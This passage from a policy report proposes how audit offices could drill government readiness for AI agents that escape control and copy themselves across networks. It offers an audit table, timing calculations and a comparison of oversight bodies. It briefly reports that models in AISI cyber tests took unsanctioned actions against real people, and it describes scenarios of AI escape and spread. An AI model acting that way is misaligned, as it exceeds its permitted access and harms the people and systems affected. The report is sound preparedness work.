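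PM&C recommended that the government consider making AI companies report safety incidents within a set time. Australia accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November, but that did not create a reporting duty or set a date for one, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). An auditor could check next year whether the government had considered the idea, but that check would be easy to pass.

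### What expert reports recommend

Two American reports go further than these governments have. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that a government must be able to see AI risks coming, change policy quickly, and contain an incident. Its recommendations for containing incidents include regular tabletop exercises, in which officials and companies talk through an imagined emergency, and a way to review incidents afterwards. It also recommends that a working group of agencies report regularly to Congress on emerging risks.

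Wasil and colleagues also recommend a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, a dedicated emergency unit, and regular government interviews with employees of AI companies. They suggest that, in the first 48 hours after detecting signs of a runaway AI research project, the government should halt development of the system, secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy), and bring together experts on AI and national security.

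The two reports differ on how far the government should go. CNAS wants to avoid burdensome regulation but asks for a plan to require companies to share information if voluntary arrangements prove inadequate. Wasil and colleagues think the United States would probably nationalise advanced AI development in their loss-of-control scenario. Both reports call for written plans, practice, and a clear division of responsibility between agencies. An auditor can use these as criteria whatever the government decides about nationalisation.

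### A worked audit plan

Suppose that one Saturday evening AI agents use a supplier's account to get into the invented benefits agency's network. They find passwords, copy themselves, and start moving into other departments' networks. At first, nobody knows whether criminals sent them or a company lost control of them.

The plan in the table would test five parts of the response. No audit office appears to have published such a plan, so this one is an illustration, and its time limits are invented.

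| Part | Question | Criterion | Evidence | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Would staff notice the agents? | Staff notice within 30 minutes at any hour | Unannounced test with harmless software, network logs | Nobody notices in time, or staff notice but tell no other department |
| Authority to act | Can someone on duty cut off the network? | A named person on every shift may do so without asking | Written authority, a weekend call to the duty officer | The duty officer has to find a senior official first |
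| Containment | Can staff stop the spread? | No test software reaches a second network | Supervised disconnection, records of traffic afterwards | The software gets through, or a supplier's account stays open |
| Continuity of services | Would people still get urgent payments? | The agency can make them for three days without its network | A day's work by hand, a count of payments, stocks and staffing for two more days | Urgent claims go unpaid |
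| Recovery | Can the agency restore its systems safely? | A clean copy of each vital system runs within three days | Staff rebuild one system from an offline backup while auditors watch | The backup is missing, damaged or newer than the break-in |

Official advice supports some of these criteria. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told organisations to test their response plans, train their teams, and focus on rapid containment and recovery, according to Cyber Daily. The Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber intelligence agency, tells organisations to make a named executive accountable for the risk from attackers who use AI. None of this advice sets the 30-minute limit, so the auditor would have to agree that figure with technical experts beforehand and publish the reasons for it.

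**Warning** can also come from outside. If an AI company discovers on Saturday night that its model has got into a government network, it needs to reach someone who understands the message. The auditor could ask a company to send a test warning to the address or number it would use in a real incident, then time how long the warning takes to reach the duty officer. The Australian case suggests that this test could be revealing. The proposed British rule would be little help here because it allows 24 hours for a report, which is soon enough to warn other organisations but far too late to stop agents that spread within an hour.

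The test software should be a simple program that can do only what its programmers wrote. An AI agent would make the test more realistic but also riskier, because it could cause the kind of incident the auditors are studying. During AISI's cyber tests, models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

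The duty officer should have **authority to act** without first working out what kind of incident it is. Australian officials lost time partly because they were unsure whether their incident was new. The auditor could give the officer ambiguous evidence, such as an unfamiliar account copying files at high speed, and see whether they act on it. A good rule would require the officer to disconnect the network on seeing that behaviour, whether the cause is a criminal, an escaped model or a faulty program.

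Someone also has to lead across departments. Australia's national crisis framework assigns a lead minister and agency to each of 14 types of hazard. An article in The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues that AI incidents don't fit neatly into any of these types and that the government should add a separate category with its own crisis plan. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet put more emphasis on the existing hazards, saying that the agencies that lead on them should reassess their plans because AI will change many kinds of emergency. The government could do both, but a separate category would be easier to audit because auditors could ask for one plan and question one official.

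**Containment** takes more than disconnecting one network, because the agents may hold passwords for other departments or run on computers the government does not control. The auditor should therefore check whether staff can cancel every supplier's access and know whom to call at the company whose model the agents use, since that company may be able to shut the agents off. If the attackers downloaded the model and run it themselves, no company can do this, and the government has to rely on its own defences.

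**Continuity** is the part of the plan that requires the least knowledge of AI. A department that copes with a failure for one day may still be unable to cope on the third, when its printed lists are out of date and its staff are exhausted. The auditor should therefore also check the stocks and rotas for a longer failure.

**Recovery** is probably the hardest part to judge, since nobody can easily prove that no agents remain. Comparing dates can show whether backups are too recent to be safe. If agents enter on 1 March, staff notice on 22 March and the agency keeps backups for 14 days, every backup dates from after the break-in and may contain a copy of the agents. Departments also need to agree the order in which they reconnect, or one that hasn't cleaned its systems may reinfect one that has.

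### A drill in which everyone is too late

Suppose the auditors' test produces these results. Staff notice the software after 30 minutes. The alert then takes two hours to reach an official who can order a shutdown, and that official takes another six hours to give the order. The software takes one hour to get from one network to the next.

response time = detection + escalation + shutdown order = 0.5 + 2 + 6 = 8.5 hours

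If the government has 40 connected networks and the software spreads from each one it has reached to one new network every hour, the number of networks reached doubles every hour until it has reached all 40.

| Event | Time since entry | Networks reached |
|---|---|---|
| Software enters | 0 | 1 |
| Staff notice | 30 minutes | 1 |
| Alert reaches the right official | 2 hours 30 minutes | 4 |
| Official orders a shutdown | 8 hours 30 minutes | All 40 |

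Detection works, because staff notice the software while it is still in one network. Escalation is the first step to fail, because it takes two hours and starts with only 30 minutes left. The shutdown order then adds the longest delay. The software has reached every network by the sixth hour, so the order comes too late to protect any of them. This calculation leaves out the time engineers would need to carry out the order.

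A manager who sees these results might want to improve the slowest step or buy better detection software. Neither would be enough.

| Change | Response time | In time? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours 30 minutes | No |
| Instant detection | 8 hours | No |
| Instant escalation | 6 hours 30 minutes | No |
| Instant shutdown order | 2 hours 30 minutes | No |
| Duty officer disconnects the network in 10 minutes, without asking | 40 minutes | Yes |

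The last change works because it removes two steps instead of speeding one up. It is easy to write into a plan, but senior officials have to trust a duty officer with a decision that could stop benefit payments on a false alarm. If the officer mistakenly disconnects the network four times a year for two hours each time, the agency loses eight hours of service. The Australian Signals Directorate advises boards to accept more risk of brief outages in internet services so that staff can fix security flaws quickly. A similar argument applies to false alarms. Ministers should decide how many are acceptable, and the NAO could then check whether the agency's rules match that decision.

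The result also depends on the assumed speed of the attack. In May 2026 the Australian government told its agencies that frontier AI was shortening attacks from days to hours, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. An audit report should therefore state the fastest attack the department could have contained.

One successful drill could also be luck. Even if a department contained the software in ten out of ten unannounced drills, its true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Auditors are unlikely to get permission for many full drills, but they could repeat the easiest parts, such as the call to the duty officer, every month.

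### The case for audit offices

No source discussed here argues specifically for or against audit offices auditing readiness for a severe AI incident. The reasoning below is this report's own, except where it names someone who holds a view.

The main reason to have an audit office assess readiness is its independence. In Britain, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are designing the response to incidents with AI agents, so they would be judging their own work if they also assessed it. The review of departments' cyber defences after the DWP attack is also internal. Internal reviews can be frank, as PM&C's was about the government's procedures, but ministers can choose a review's terms and decide whether to publish it.

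An audit office also has access to nearly every department. It can follow a single alert from the benefits agency to the cyber agency and then to the Cabinet Office, and read each one's records of the same night. Each department may have a reasonable account of what it did, and the delay may have happened as the alert passed from one to another.

An audit office's permanence is important because governments reorganise. Britain's cabinet committee on AI is new, and the next prime minister could abolish it. An audit office can repeat a drill two years later under a different government and publish both results. Its reports go to legislators, who can summon the officials responsible.

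Australia offers some evidence that auditors can find weak points before an AI incident without predicting the incident itself. In June 2024 the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) found that Services Australia was only partly effective at managing cyber incidents and was not well placed to keep its services running or recover after a major one, according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The incident involving OpenAI affected the same agency about two years later. But PM&C mainly criticised OpenAI's disclosure and the government's handling of an unfamiliar event, and an audit of ordinary cyber incidents could easily miss both problems.

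ANAO has also audited the national crisis framework. Its *Auditor-General Report No.5 2024–25* (2024) examines whether the government has arrangements to review and test its preparedness, and an AI audit would need to examine the same thing. According to ANAO, PM&C agreed to all four recommendations. Auditors could reuse much of this approach and add the drill.

### The case against

Audit offices have little technical knowledge of advanced AI. Caputo describes a general version of this problem, in which government needs experts to deal with new technology, but their work then becomes too complicated for courts and legislators to check. He quotes US Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens, who said during a case about pollution rules, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." An auditor who does not understand how AI agents hide in a network may also defer to the agency.

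This is less of a problem for the drill than for the model tests described earlier. Timing a telephone call or counting payments takes no special expertise, but designing the test software and searching a rebuilt system for leftovers would require specialists, whom the audit office could borrow or hire.

The **audit criteria are unsettled**, especially for loss of control. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk first among the gaps in British AI policy. Experts are also still working out which institutions a country needs. The Future Society (2026), an AI governance non-profit, held closed sessions on that question at its latest annual meeting and called it an urgent priority. According to The Straits Times, AISI has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof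 they will work on more powerful systems.

An auditor can work around some of this by testing the response rather than the safety of the AI itself. The auditor doesn't need a theory of loss of control to see that a response took eight and a half hours rather than one. But a far more capable system could still defeat a department that passed the audit.

**Late results** are a more practical objection. Burnham wanted a rapid review within days of the DWP attack, but a normal audit would take many months. The audit office could publish the drill's timings within a few weeks and leave the causes and recommendations for a fuller report. It would have to give the department time to fix any weakness that an attacker could use.

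The most serious objection is that an audit could give false reassurance. Suppose half of all departments could contain the agents. A review of documents passes 95% of the capable departments, but also 80% of the others, because a convincing plan is easy to write. A department that passes then has a 54% chance of being capable, up from 50% before the review. If a drill passes 80% of capable departments and 20% of the others, a pass raises the chance to 80%. One in five of the departments that pass the drill would still fail in a real incident, and a minister might describe every department that passed as ready.

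Auditors can reduce this danger by reporting measured times instead of a verdict such as "prepared", but they cannot control how politicians quote the report. The danger would grow if a good audit result brought legal benefits. Caputo proposes that courts should defer to agencies that have audited their own AI tools against set standards. That might encourage better testing, but it would also give agencies a reason to look for the most lenient auditor.

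These objections are good reasons not to leave the whole job to an audit office, but weaker reasons to exclude audit offices altogether, because a drill without an independent observer can also mislead people.

### Other candidates

AI testing bodies have the technical knowledge that audit offices lack. AISI employs over a hundred technical experts (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). It could tell auditors how fast current models spread through a network, the most important number in the drill. But it depends on companies' cooperation, has had an incident of its own, and would probably help to manage a real emergency. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have a similar conflict of interest if Congress followed CNAS's advice and made it the government's lead on AI risks, because an audit would then have to cover the centre too.

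Testing bodies also don't answer to legislators the way auditors do. In September 2026 a Commons committee complained that AISI took almost two months to answer a meeting request and then offered a date when MPs would be away, according to a letter published by UK Parliament. One scheduling dispute is little evidence about AISI's work, but a body that reports on preparedness should make time for the people who need its reports.

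Legislative committees can act in public and faster than an audit office. In January 2026 Meg Hillier, chair of the Commons Treasury Committee, said she did "not feel confident" that the financial system was prepared for a major AI incident, according to Claims Journal (2026). After the escape that affected Hugging Face, the chair of the science committee asked the government, in a letter published by UK Parliament, what reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate.

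In October the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns, then put their evidence to the companies (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). It also questioned AISI and senior officials, and it plans to assess the protections proposed for the cyber security bill.

MPs can therefore get answers from people whom auditors could not compel to speak. But committees have few staff and move on to other subjects, so they are better at demanding a drill than running one. A minister can also tell them that a plan exists without having to show that it works.

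**A new body** could combine technical skill with legal powers. Wasil and colleagues suggest placing government auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and Burnham has also raised the idea of placing independent experts there. These inspectors could see a model's behaviour before it escaped, which would provide much of the useful warning. In his October speech, Narayan recalled that Britain's early factory laws achieved little because nobody could enforce them until 1833, when Parliament created an inspectorate, which began with four inspectors.

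That history also shows how small a new body may be at first. Parliament would have to pass a law, and the body would then need to recruit people AI companies also want to hire. If ministers appointed its head and controlled its budget, it might be no more independent than AISI. A new body would be the best choice for inspecting companies, but waiting for it would be a poor reason to delay testing departments.

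### Dividing the work

A sensible arrangement would give each institution the part it can do best.

| Task | Who | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Decide how much disruption and risk to accept | Ministers, answering to the legislature | It is a political choice |
| Estimate how fast AI agents could spread | AISI or its US counterpart | They test the models |
| Build and run the test software | Security specialists from outside the department | They can do it safely |
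| Choose the departments and the date, watch the drill, check the records, publish the results | Audit office | It is independent and can return later |
| Question officials about failures | Legislative committee | It can do so in public |
| Inspect AI companies | A new body with legal powers | Audit offices have no general right to do this |

The audit office should choose the date of the drill and tell as few people as possible. If the department chooses it, the department can have its best staff ready. The office should also get its estimate of attack speed in writing before the drill, so that nobody can lower it after seeing the result. If AISI's experts help to build the response that the drill tests, the office needs a second opinion on that estimate from someone outside government.

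Sharing the work this way can produce the same confusion that the drill is meant to find. AISI might assume that the auditors had checked the backups, while the auditors assumed that the security specialists had. One person at the audit office should keep the list of checks and refuse to publish a result for any part that nobody tested.

An audit office could start without waiting for a new law or a large budget. It could choose 20 departments, phone each department's duty officer at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, and describe an unfamiliar program that is copying itself between computers. It would ask whether the officer is allowed to disconnect the network, how they would do it and whom they would warn. The calls would take one night, and the auditors could brief a committee on the answers that week.
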